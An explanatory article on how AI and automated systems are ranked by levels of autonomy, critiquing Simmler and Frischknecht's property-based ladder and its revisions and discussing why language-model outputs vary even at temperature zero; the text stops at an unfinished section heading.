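# Levels of autonomy for AI systems: ranking by adaptivity, output indeterminacy and self-reconfiguration

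## Automation, autonomy and the idea of ranking systems by level

Levels of autonomy are ordered categories that describe how independently a machine works. They form a ladder, typically with four to ten levels, in which each level supposedly shows more autonomy than the one below. At the bottom are machines that leave every decision to a person, or programs whose every step a programmer fixed in advance. At the top are machines that act without supervision, or that learn and change as they operate. Engineers use these schemes to compare designs and plan products, and lawyers and managers use them to work out who is responsible for what a machine does.

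The word "or" in those descriptions matters because a machine can act unsupervised without learning, or learn but act only with a person's approval. Much of the disagreement about ranking systems by level starts with this distinction between acting unsupervised and learning.

### Two questions about one machine

Automation means a machine performing all or part of a task that a person used to perform. Published definitions stay close to this, but their small differences matter. *Automation*, a chapter in a 2003 design standard used by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, defines it as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter also titled *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) adopts a wider definition from earlier research, which includes functions that a person could conceivably carry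 out. This covers work no person ever did, such as guessing the next word for millions of people as they type.

The FAA's word "independent" makes automation hard to distinguish from technical autonomy, which usually means how independently a machine carries out its task. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, argue for keeping them apart. On their reading of the literature, research on automation is about "who does what?", while research on autonomy is about how much freedom the technology has in completing its task.

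Their example is a physician who diagnoses patients with the help of a computer program. The degree of automation depends on how much of the work the program takes over. The program might suggest several diagnoses once someone has typed in the symptoms, or it might choose a single diagnosis and order the medication itself. The degree of autonomy depends on how the program does its part of the work. The program might be closed software with a restricted set of data and clearly defined rules, or it might draw data from networks and other programs, learn from earlier diagnoses and adjust its behavior.

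A system can be highly automated but have little autonomy, or the reverse. If a hospital connects a fixed table of symptoms and drugs directly to its pharmacy, automation is high because no physician takes part in prescribing, but autonomy is low because anyone with the table could predict every prescription. Another hospital might have a program that retrains itself each night on new cases but only shows the physician a list of suggestions. Its automation is low because the physician decides everything, but its autonomy is high because nobody can predict what next month's list will look like. In the first hospital, someone ought to ask whether a person should check a prescription before the patient gets the drug, and in the second, whether the physician can understand where a suggestion came from.

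Autonomy is harder to define than automation. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy an autonomous being gives laws to itself. Simmler and Frischknecht note that the technical use is far less demanding. The technical term still has more than one sense. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient, while a Mars rover under the tight control of NASA engineers has little self-directedness, however well it copes with the terrain. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way of classifying AI systems, uses "autonomy" to mean the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational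 control, and notes that engineers still largely lack a shared understanding of the word.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The best-known ranking by level comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in the MIT laboratory report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people search for, handle and recover objects under water by remote control. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance because the place where it works is too dangerous or too hard to reach. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes the early ones as little more than a camera in place of the operator's eyes and motors in place of the operator's limbs.

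According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank saw that nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for such a demanding setting, so they looked for a compromise that would offer some of the benefits. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. They also proposed the ladder, a table of ten intermediate arrangements between person and computer.

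At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer proposes a single action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Most readers now meet these levels as a ten-line list, but the original 1978 table ran to three pages. It set out what the person does and what the computer does in separate columns, with arrows showing which steps depended on which, whereas the list mostly describes the computer's side. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one small decision and not a whole job. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched the levels to cover all the activity of complex systems. Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about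 this too, and remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan said more recently that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

### Order without distance

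Ranking machines by level of autonomy rests on three assumptions. The first is that the levels are ordered, so that one of any two is higher. The second is that each system belongs on only one level, so that two careful people with the same facts would place it on the same one. The third is that a higher level means more autonomy, rather than just something different.

Levels of autonomy form at best an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distance between them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types of scale. A nominal scale only names categories, as blood groups do. An ordinal scale ranks them, as finishing places in a race do, without showing how far the second runner was behind the winner. An interval scale adds equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as kilograms do. On an ordinal scale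 of autonomy, the step from level 1 to level 2 need not equal the step from level 4 to level 5, and a system at level 4 does not have twice the autonomy of one at level 2.

Sheridan and Verplank's ladder shows how much the size of a single step can vary. If the operator has left the room, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The change from level 8 to level 9 is much smaller, because the computer acts by itself at both levels and only the reporting differs. At level 8 it reports what it has done only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if its own program selects the event for reporting.

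Arithmetic on level numbers is misleading because the numbers are only labels, and any others in the same order would serve equally well. Suppose a company has one system at level 1 and one at level 5, while a rival has two at level 3. Both average 3. Relabelling the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 keeps their order but raises the first company's average to 25.5, while the rival's stays at 3. The averages were equal only because of the labels chosen, so they carried no information about autonomy.

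Some critics doubt that the levels are even ordinal. Johnson and colleagues compare two functions in the 1978 scheme, collecting the options and choosing among them. Collecting may be the more powerful function, despite appearances, if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. A computer at level 3, which narrows the choice to a few options, could then shape the outcome more than one at level 5 whose operator knows the alternatives. This objection seems hard to answer for any scale that combines several functions into one number.

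In the same paper, Johnson and colleagues explain why it is difficult to give each system a single level. They consider a machine around level 6 that can collect options, select one and act on it, but does each of these only when a person asks or approves. Its level classes it as semi-autonomous, yet it is fully autonomous in terms of self-sufficiency, since it can do all the work, and has no autonomy in terms of self-directedness. A level also depends on the size of the task, so it is meaningful only when the task is clear. A simple thermostat switches the heating on and off without asking or telling anyone, which is level 10 for that one decision, but it does very little of the larger task of keeping a household comfortable at a reasonable cost. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation, and that almost any machine would count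 as fully autonomous if its task were defined narrowly enough.

### Two families of ladder

The format spread despite these doubts. Porter and colleagues trace it back further than Sheridan and Verplank, to a 1950s classification of factory automation, and list later versions for cars, ships, aircraft, trains, farm machinery, mines, surgical robots and spacecraft. Most of these give a system one overall level. They all concern how far the machine can do without its operator, but they define this differently. Some are based on whether the machine decides and acts by itself, others on whether a person remains only as a fallback, and others on how long the machine can keep going.

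Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the levels of driving automation and several recent scales for AI agents (AI programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) all rank a system by how much a person still decides, approves or watches. Simmler and Frischknecht's first scale, for automation, does the same.

A property-based scale ranks systems by features of the machine, such as learning or unpredictable output. It draws more on sociology, computer ethics and research on software agents than on the engineering of cockpits and control rooms. For a long time, researchers in these fields mostly listed the abilities a machine would need to count as autonomous, such as reacting to its surroundings, interacting with others and adapting. They didn't say how the abilities combined or which counted for more. Some did propose degrees. Simmler and Frischknecht cite the sociologists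 Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who in 2002 distinguished the capacity to cause a change, the capacity to act in one way or another, and the capacity to act on intentions. Simmler and Frischknecht found no existing scale that suited them, so they built a second one, for technical autonomy, from properties of the machine.

Property-based ladders are still the less common kind. Porter and colleagues found that few single-level schemes explicitly cover a system's design, such as whether it follows encoded rules or uses machine learning, or whether its output for a given input stays the same or improves over time.

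The two families of scales can rank the same machine at opposite ends. The thermostat ranks at the top of a scale based on the human's role, at least for its one small decision, and at the bottom of a scale based on the system's properties. Mixing the two families on one scale hides this difference. Simmler and Frischknecht point to the US road-safety regulator's 2013 scale for vehicles, which ran from "no automation" to "autonomous", as though autonomy were just a high degree of automation.

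### What happens inside the machine

An observer can often place a system on a human-role ladder just by watching the operator, but a property-based ladder requires some knowledge of the machine itself. Four terms cover most of what the observer needs to know.

A system takes in an input, which for the diagnostic program might be a patient's symptoms, and produces an output, such as a warning. Parameters are the stored numbers that determine how the system turns input into output. A very crude program might check for meningitis by giving 2 points for fever, 3 for a stiff neck and 1 for a headache, and warning the physician at 5 points or more. Those four numbers are its parameters. A patient with fever and a stiff neck scores 5, which triggers the warning, while a patient with fever and a headache scores 3, which does not. A large neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots,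 has billions of parameters, most of which mean nothing to a human reader on their own.

The internal state is what the system holds in memory at a given moment. If the program asks its questions one at a time, its state includes the running score. Suppose it asks about fever last. The answer "yes" sets off the warning when the score already stands at 3, from a stiff neck, and does not when it stands at 1, from a headache. In general the output depends on all three:

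output = f(input, state; parameters)

where f stands for the procedure the system follows. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs even though no parameter has moved and nothing random has happened.

A programmer can set parameters by hand, or a training procedure can find their values. The procedure runs the program on past cases with known answers and adjusts the parameters when the output is wrong. Suppose one of those cases is a meningitis patient who had a headache and a stiff neck but no fever. The crude program gives this patient 4 points and misses the case. Raising the value of a stiff neck from 3 to 4 brings the score to 5, which triggers the warning, while fever with a headache still scores only 3. Real training makes many small adjustments like this, using large collections of examples.

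Using the model is separate from training it, and usually leaves its parameters unchanged. The program computes scores for new patients with the parameters that training produced. A chatbot normally works the same way, though users may think it learns as they talk to it. If a user gives a name at the start of a conversation, the chatbot can use it ten minutes later because the conversation's text is part of the model's input. That text changes the program's state but normally not its parameters, so a new conversation starts without the name unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in.

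Some systems keep training while they are in use. For example, a hospital program that retrains every night may score a patient on Tuesday differently from an identical patient on Monday, because its parameters changed overnight.

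## How a ladder is built from yes-or-no properties

Few of the people who are accountable for a machine's actions can inspect its parameters. Simmler and Frischknecht, who worked at the law school and a public-governance institute of the University of St. Gallen, therefore designed their taxonomy for people with little or no technical training. A lawyer or a hospital manager should be able to assign a system to a level by answering a few simple questions about it. There are many more possible combinations of answers than levels.

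### Choosing the properties

Simmler and Frischknecht began with a literature review. They searched databases for terms such as "classification" and "taxonomy", and reused existing schemes wherever they could.

Simmler and Frischknecht then chose the axes, keeping a candidate only if it significantly shaped how person and machine work together and clearly brought out the differences between the two. Only automation and technical autonomy met both criteria. Some earlier researchers had used complexity as an axis, but Simmler and Frischknecht regarded it as a consequence of advanced technology and not necessarily a core feature of the collaboration.

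Next they treated each axis as a continuum from "none" to "all" and started a new level wherever the machine gained a task or an ability that made a significant difference. They judged significance largely by how people would perceive the machine and assign responsibility for what it did. A new level may therefore take little engineering effort. Adding a random element to an opaque program can take one line of code, but it moves the program up a level because nobody can be sure of the result any more.

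Finally, they checked whether the levels were clear, comprehensible and practicable. They seem to have relied on their own judgment, since they don't report a trial in which non-experts used the scale or two people scored the same system separately.

For the autonomy axis, Simmler and Frischknecht looked for the properties that researchers most often associate with autonomous machines, and settled on four. Two came from an observation about how people use the word: "We tend to call something 'autonomous' if it appears untraceable." People may find a machine untraceable because they cannot follow its steps (non-transparency) or because they cannot be certain of its output (output indeterminacy). Simmler and Frischknecht treat these as separate properties because a machine can give the same answer every time even if no one can see how it got there.

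Adaptivity, the ability to change behavior based on experience, came up repeatedly in the literature. Some researchers treated it as necessary for a machine to count as an agent, others as optional. Openness came from research on interaction. If a machine can cooperate with other machines or collect its own data, nobody can foresee which systems it will deal with or what information it will take in.

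### Four questions and five levels

Each property has its own question:

- **Non-transparency:** Can the user or an observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
- **Output indeterminacy:** Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- **Adaptivity:** Can the system learn from its experience?
- **Openness:** Can the system expand its original input, for example by cooperating with other systems or gathering data flexibly?

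A "yes" to the questions about tracing and repeatability means less autonomy, while a "yes" to those about learning and input means more. After answering all four, the user looks for the matching combination among the five levels. The examples in the table are Simmler and Frischknecht's own.

| Level | Name | Non-transparent | Indeterminate | Adaptive | Open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
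| 1 | Deterministic system | No | No | No | No | A simple calculator |
| 2 | Non-transparent system | Yes | No | No | No | A program that weighs several factors in a way its operator cannot fully trace |
| 3 | Indetermined system | Yes | Yes | No | No | A program with a deliberate chance factor |
| 4 | Adaptable system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A system that uses a machine-learning algorithm |
| 5 | Open system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A machine-learning system connected to an internet database with new learning data |

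A bank's loan program could pass through all five levels. At level 1 it approves anyone whose income is at least three times the repayments, and a clerk can check the result by hand. At level 2 it weighs dozens of factors. The same application still gets the same answer every time, but the clerk can't tell how much each factor counted. At level 3 the answer also depends on something the programmer could not know in advance, such as that day's interest rate. Simmler and Frischknecht also put programs that use deliberate randomness at this level. At level 4 the program adjusts its weights as borrowers repay or default, and at level 5 it also collects new data from the internet or from other banks' programs.

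Each step up adds another reason the clerk can't explain or predict the program's decisions, and this gives the levels their order. Simmler and Frischknecht describe nearly every step as an increase in opacity, so their scale measures how hard it is for a person to follow and predict what the machine does.

Frischknecht later tested whether people respond differently to machines at different levels. Her doctoral thesis, *Technical autonomy in human-machine collaboration* (2022), contains two online experiments, one with 288 participants on general social perceptions and one with 341 on decisions in organizations. Participants attributed more agency and competence to the more autonomous systems and were more willing to rely on them. The effect was especially clear for systems described as adaptive, or as both adaptive and open.

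These results support the top of the ladder better than the bottom. They are weaker evidence that people react when a program changes from transparent to opaque, or its output from fixed to variable. People were also more willing to rely on the systems that are supposed to be harder to explain, which is a little worrying, and Frischknecht recommends caution in introducing those systems.

### The automation axis

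For automation, Simmler and Frischknecht could borrow existing levels. They took four from Mica Endsley's 1987 work on expert systems for aircraft cockpits and added one from the sociologist Johannes Weyer:

1. The machine suggests options and the person decides.
2. The machine selects one option and carries it out if the person approves.
3. The machine carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it.
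4. The machine acts and then informs the person.
5. The machine acts without informing anyone.

The taxonomy has no level for purely manual work because it covers only work that people and machines share. The machine acts alone at both levels 4 and 5. Simmler and Frischknecht separate them because a person who knows what the machine has done still has a role in the process, and this affects how others see the arrangement.

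The two axes form a grid of 25 cells. Simmler and Frischknecht illustrate it with two self-driving cars, both at automation level 5 because neither needs human intervention. One car never learns and follows fixed rules, so the same information always leads to the same predefined output. Its autonomy is at level 1 or 2, depending on whether anyone can trace how it reaches that output. The other car learns, adapts and exchanges information with other systems, which puts it at autonomy level 5.

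The difference would matter after a crash, though a passenger might not notice it. Investigators could run the rule-based car's program again on the recorded data and expect the same behavior. The learning car's program might have changed since then, and information the car received from another system might have helped cause the crash.

The grid applies to lasting functions, such as driving a car or diagnosing patients. Simmler and Frischknecht point out that any single act a machine takes over would count as fully automated, as the thermostat's switching does. The grid does not cover whether a machine should do the task, which they regard as a separate question.

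They suggest that future researchers could base precautions on a system's position along the two axes, with more monitoring for systems high on both, but this would only work if every system had a position.

### Eleven profiles without a level

Four yes-or-no questions allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets of answers, or profiles. The ladder covers five of them. The other eleven have no level, including some that belong to ordinary systems.

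One is a lottery program with published code that picks the winning ticket with random numbers. Anyone can follow its steps, including the random draw, so it is transparent. But the same list of tickets can produce a different winner each time, so its output is indeterminate. It can't be at level 1 or 2, where output is fixed, or at any higher level, where the system must be non-transparent. Simmler and Frischknecht could reply that nobody can trace a random draw. But if the program keeps a public record of the numbers it draws, anyone can retrace the result afterwards.

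Another is a spam filter that learns by a fixed rule. Whenever the user marks a message as junk, the filter raises the weights of the words in it by a set amount. It has too many weights for the user to follow, so it is non-transparent as well as adaptive. Its output is still reproducible, because two copies that have processed the same messages in the same order will always classify the next one the same way.

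Simmler and Frischknecht would probably still call the filter indeterminate, which would put it at level 4, since the same message might get through on Monday and go to the junk folder on Friday. But the question about repeatability can also be read so that the input includes everything the filter has learned from so far. On that reading, the same input always leads to the same output, and the filter has no level.

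A third is a language model with fixed parameters that can search the web. Many chatbots work roughly this way. Such a system is non-transparent, open because it can fetch information that its makers did not specify, and indeterminate because the pages it finds may change. But it does not learn from its experience, so it lacks the adaptivity that the only level for open systems requires.

An assessor could choose the nearest level in several ways. One is to start at level 1 and add a level for each property the system has. Another is to go by the system's highest property on the ladder, so that any adaptive system is at least at level 4. A stricter rule is to climb from the bottom and stop at the first missing property. These rules give the same level for each of the ladder's five profiles, but they disagree on all three systems above.

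| System | Count the properties | Go by the highest property | Stop at the first missing property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery program with published code | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Spam filter with reproducible output | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Fixed model with web access | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 3 |

Counting can also produce odd results. It puts the fixed model at level 4, the level for adaptable systems, even though the model originally had no level because it could not adapt.

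The ladder works without such rules only if systems always have the properties in one fixed order, with non-transparency first, then indeterminacy, adaptivity and openness. Every adaptive system must also be indeterminate and non-transparent, and every open system must have all the other properties. Survey researchers call a set of yes-or-no items with this pattern a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Arithmetic tasks can come close to it, because a pupil who can do long division can almost always subtract, and one who can subtract can almost always count. A teacher who knows how many of these tasks a pupil can do can therefore usually tell which ones. Researchers check for the pattern by looking for pupils who break it. Simmler and Frischknecht report no such check on a sample of machines.

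They do argue for part of the order, saying that once a system can learn, nobody can completely determine or track it, because both its input and its route to the output may change. If adaptivity always brings indeterminacy and non-transparency, six of the eleven missing profiles are impossible, including the spam filter's.

That still leaves five combinations. One is the lottery program's, which is transparent but has indeterminate output. The other four are open but not adaptive, like the fixed model with web access. To rule out all five, Simmler and Frischknecht would have to show that indeterminate output always makes a system opaque and that open systems are always adaptive. The lottery program and the web-connected model suggest that neither is true.

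Even without a fixed order of properties, one profile ranks above another if it has all the same properties and at least one more. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. The 16 profiles form 120 pairs, of which this rule ranks 65 and leaves 55 undecided. The lottery program and the spam filter are an undecided pair, since only the program has indeterminate output and only the filter is non-transparent and adaptive. Ranking them requires a judgment about which properties matter more. The four properties can be put in 24 orders, and each order produces a different ladder.

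Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that their yes-or-no answers simplify properties that can each be present to varying degrees. They consider this simplification necessary to keep the taxonomy practical. They also say that the exact number of levels matters less than recognizing that autonomy comes in degrees.

This is a reasonable defense of treating a mostly opaque system as opaque. It doesn't address the missing profiles, though, because the answers for the lottery program are clear and still match no level. Reporting the four answers instead of a level would take an assessor hardly any extra work and would cover every system.

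The more recent *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach for a different purpose. It sorts the decisions inside a software system into levels according to when they become fixed. It then describes the system by its "adaptive range", the set of levels at which the system can adapt without human intervention, so the system need not be reduced to a single number. The paper adds two separate axes for what the levels can't represent.

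### Two revisions of the ladder

Simmler and Frischknecht expected that new technology might require changes to their taxonomy and said others could easily extend and refine it. At least two groups have done so, and both changed which combinations of properties have a level.

*Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels to describe how people and AI systems create things together. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a catalog of risks from general-purpose AI, written largely for people who draft safety standards. The last three rows of the table show where each version would put the three systems that caused trouble above.

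| | Simmler and Frischknecht | Gaggioli and colleagues | Gipiškis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Deterministic and transparent | Deterministic and transparent | Deterministic and transparent |
| Level 2 | Deterministic but non-transparent | Deterministic but opaque | Deterministic but non-transparent |
| Level 3 | Indeterminate and non-transparent | Deterministic but adaptive | Indeterminate and transparent |
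| Level 4 | Level 3 plus adaptivity | Indeterminate and adaptive | Level 3 plus adaptivity |
| Level 5 | Level 4 plus openness | Open and co-evolving | Level 4 plus cooperation |
| Level 6 | None | None | Level 5 plus self-modification or self-replication |
| Lottery program with published code | No level | No level | Level 3 |
| Spam filter with reproducible output | Level 4 or no level | Level 3 | No level |
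| Fixed model with web access | No level | No level on a strict reading | No level |

Gaggioli and colleagues put adaptivity before indeterminacy. The spam filter then fits at level 3, but the opaque program with a chance factor, which was Simmler and Frischknecht's own example for that level, no longer does. It can't be at level 2 because its output varies, or at level 4 because it does not learn.

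The change also conflicts with the argument for the original order. If Simmler and Frischknecht are right that a learning system can't be fully determined, no system could be at the new level 3. If they are wrong, the main argument for the original order fails. Gaggioli and colleagues present their version as an adaptation of the earlier one but do not discuss this conflict.

The difference between the two versions may come from how they define adaptability. Simmler and Frischknecht ask whether a system learns from experience, whereas Gaggioli and colleagues define adaptability as the capacity to modify behavior based on input. The looser definition could cover many programs, including some that never learn. It may also explain why Gaggioli and colleagues place systems such as GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney between levels 3 and 4. They reason that these systems adjust their output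 in response to the user's choices and reactions. Under the stricter definition, a model with fixed parameters and variable output would not be adaptive and would have no level in Gaggioli and colleagues' version.

Gipiškis and colleagues made a larger change at the top of the ladder by splitting openness into two properties: cooperation with other agents and self-modification, meaning that the system changes its own components or structure, or copies itself without human help. This gives them five properties and six levels. It also leaves more profiles without a level, because each new property doubles the number of profiles but adds only one level. Five properties allow 32 profiles, so 26 have no level.

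The split does not quite match the original property either. Simmler and Frischknecht's question about openness covered cooperation and flexible data gathering but did not mention a system rewriting itself. The revised version gives self-modification its own level, but leaves unclear where to place a system that gathers data flexibly without help from other agents.

Oddly, Gipiškis and colleagues list level 2 as non-transparent but levels 3 to 6 as transparent. A system moving from level 2 to level 3 would therefore gain indeterminate output but become transparent. Level 1 and levels 3 to 6 still form a series in which each level keeps the earlier properties and adds one. Level 2 doesn't fit in this series because none of the higher levels keeps its non-transparency.

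This may well be a mistake. In the same appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues say that systems at higher levels pose all the risks of those at lower levels and more. That could hardly be true of risks from opacity if the higher levels were transparent. Taken literally, their list puts the lottery program at level 3 but has no level for opaque neural networks with variable output, which include many of the general-purpose models their catalog covers. Marking levels 3 to 6 as non-transparent would include those networks but again leave the lottery program without a level.

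The correction would make no difference to the fixed model with web access. All three versions require a system to be adaptive before it can count as open or cooperative, so none has a level for a model that looks things up without learning from what it finds.

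## Opacity and output indeterminacy

A program can move from level 1 to level 3 on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale without becoming more capable, as long as people find it harder to trace and then harder to predict. Both steps rest on the idea that a machine is more autonomous if nobody can predict it. This idea is difficult to defend, though many people find it natural.

### From independence to unpredictability

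Researchers generally describe autonomous systems as not fully determined. If outside influences don't determine what such a system does, someone who knows all of those influences still can't be sure what it will do next. Simmler and Frischknecht reverse this inference, treating a person's uncertainty about a machine as a sign of the machine's autonomy. The reversed inference is weaker because a machine can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to autonomy, as when a worn-out printer jams at odd moments.

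They call a system "determined" if each of its conditions leads to exactly one next condition, and "deterministic" only if people can also see every step in between. Computer scientists usually call any program deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, whether or not anyone can follow the steps.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, suggest that people connect unpredictability with agency because the events they call actions usually come from something whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. People don't call a sunrise an action, because its mechanism is familiar and its timing is easy to predict. On this account, the same event can look like an action to one observer and a mechanical process to another who knows more about how it works.

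It is plausible that opacity affects how people see a machine, but the evidence is too thin to support the ranking. Simmler and Frischknecht assert the effect without testing it, and Frischknecht's later experiments found the clearest effects for systems that learn or gather their own data. Even strong evidence would only show how people see machines. That might be enough for a lawyer who wants to know whom a court will blame, but not for an engineer who wants to know how independently the machine works.

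### Predictability in military definitions

Armed forces have a more practical reason to care about predictability, since it is hard to trust a weapon with a mission if nobody can predict what it will do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a debate about whether to let military robots carry out missions on their own when human lives may be at stake.

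The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a 2017 doctrine publication since withdrawn and replaced, used predictability to help distinguish automated aircraft from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. According to the doctrine, the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, although "individual actions may not be". For example, an aircraft ordered to search a valley might be certain to search all of it, but nobody could predict which end it would start from.

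Unpredictability matters much less in this definition than in Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder. The test is whether the aircraft can understand an intention and choose how to fulfil it. An aircraft that passes will probably act unpredictably, but unpredictability isn't enough to pass, so an aircraft that picked its course at random would fail.

The ministry tied these terms to UK policy on autonomous weapons and to its interpretation of international law. It said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and warned that manufacturers often used "autonomous" for systems the UK military would call automated. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, agrees with critics who objected that the phrase about higher-level intent set a very high and possibly unattainable bar, and that many other states defined autonomy differently.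 A government that defines autonomy this strictly could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while using some that its allies would call autonomous.

A later UK definition leaves out predictability. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, reports that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory calls a system autonomous if it uses AI to decide for itself what to do. Such a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for.

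A machine that guesses can still produce the same output every time it gets the same input, though discussions of autonomous vehicles sometimes blur this distinction. Chatham House explains that a driverless car doesn't have time to work out everything other drivers might do, so it makes best guesses based on probabilities. If the car calculates a 70% chance that a cyclist will turn left, and its program brakes whenever the chance is above 50%, then identical sensor readings will always give 70% and the car will always brake. Its behavior on the road is still hard to predict because no two situations produce identical readings.

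### Where a language model's variation comes from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, vary their output by design. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the highest scores. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is:

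p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The denominator sums over all candidate tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at a temperature of 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the first token's probability rises to 54.60 / 62.99, or about 0.87.

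| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Two answers to the same prompt are more likely to diverge the longer they are. At a temperature of 0.5, two draws from these three tokens agree about 77% of the time. If every position had the same odds, two answers would match for 20 tokens in a row only about once in 200 attempts. Real text usually varies less than this, since at many positions one token is far more likely than the others, but a long answer has hundreds of positions where it could diverge.

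As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then always give the same answer.

Changing a model's temperature should be able to move it between levels on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder, even though its parameters stay the same. A fixed model without web access would be at level 3 at a temperature of 1 and at level 2 at a temperature of zero.

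### Different answers at temperature zero

Most services that run language models give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

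Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a demonstration with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero. Such errors rarely matter, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, an error can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues its output from a different token.

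This doesn't explain why the order of the additions would change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause was not the chips' parallel processing, which many engineers had blamed. Chips carry out thousands of calculations at once and might combine the results in whatever order they finish, but the operations that a language model uses to produce text don't depend on which calculation finishes first. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results every time.

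The main cause was variation in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A server groups requests from different users to save time, and its software splits up long sums differently for small and large groups. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users.

To see how much this matters, the lab gave an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

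All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Other differences appeared later in the text.

The lab then rewrote the operations responsible so that they added numbers in the same order for any batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvements. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had built on the lab's work to offer repeatable output.

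*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, another 2025 study, found that the number and version of the chips, as well as batch size, can change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt on one server may therefore give a different answer on another.

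### A lower level after a software fix

If the Qwen model runs without web access or further training, the lab's fix moves it down from level 3 to level 2. The fix doesn't change the model's parameters or abilities, and the only control it adds over the output is the ability to get the same text twice. It would be strange to call the model less independent because a computer now adds numbers in a different order.

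Simmler and Frischknecht could reply that repeatability matters for responsibility, for example after a self-driving car crash. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an investigator with the repaired software can reproduce it, but one without it might try hundreds of times without success.

This is a good reason to record whether a system's output is repeatable. But if repeatability sets the level, the level measures how well people can reconstruct what happened. That depends at least as much on the server, the records and the operator's willingness to accept slower answers as on the model.

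### What counts as an input, and who is watching

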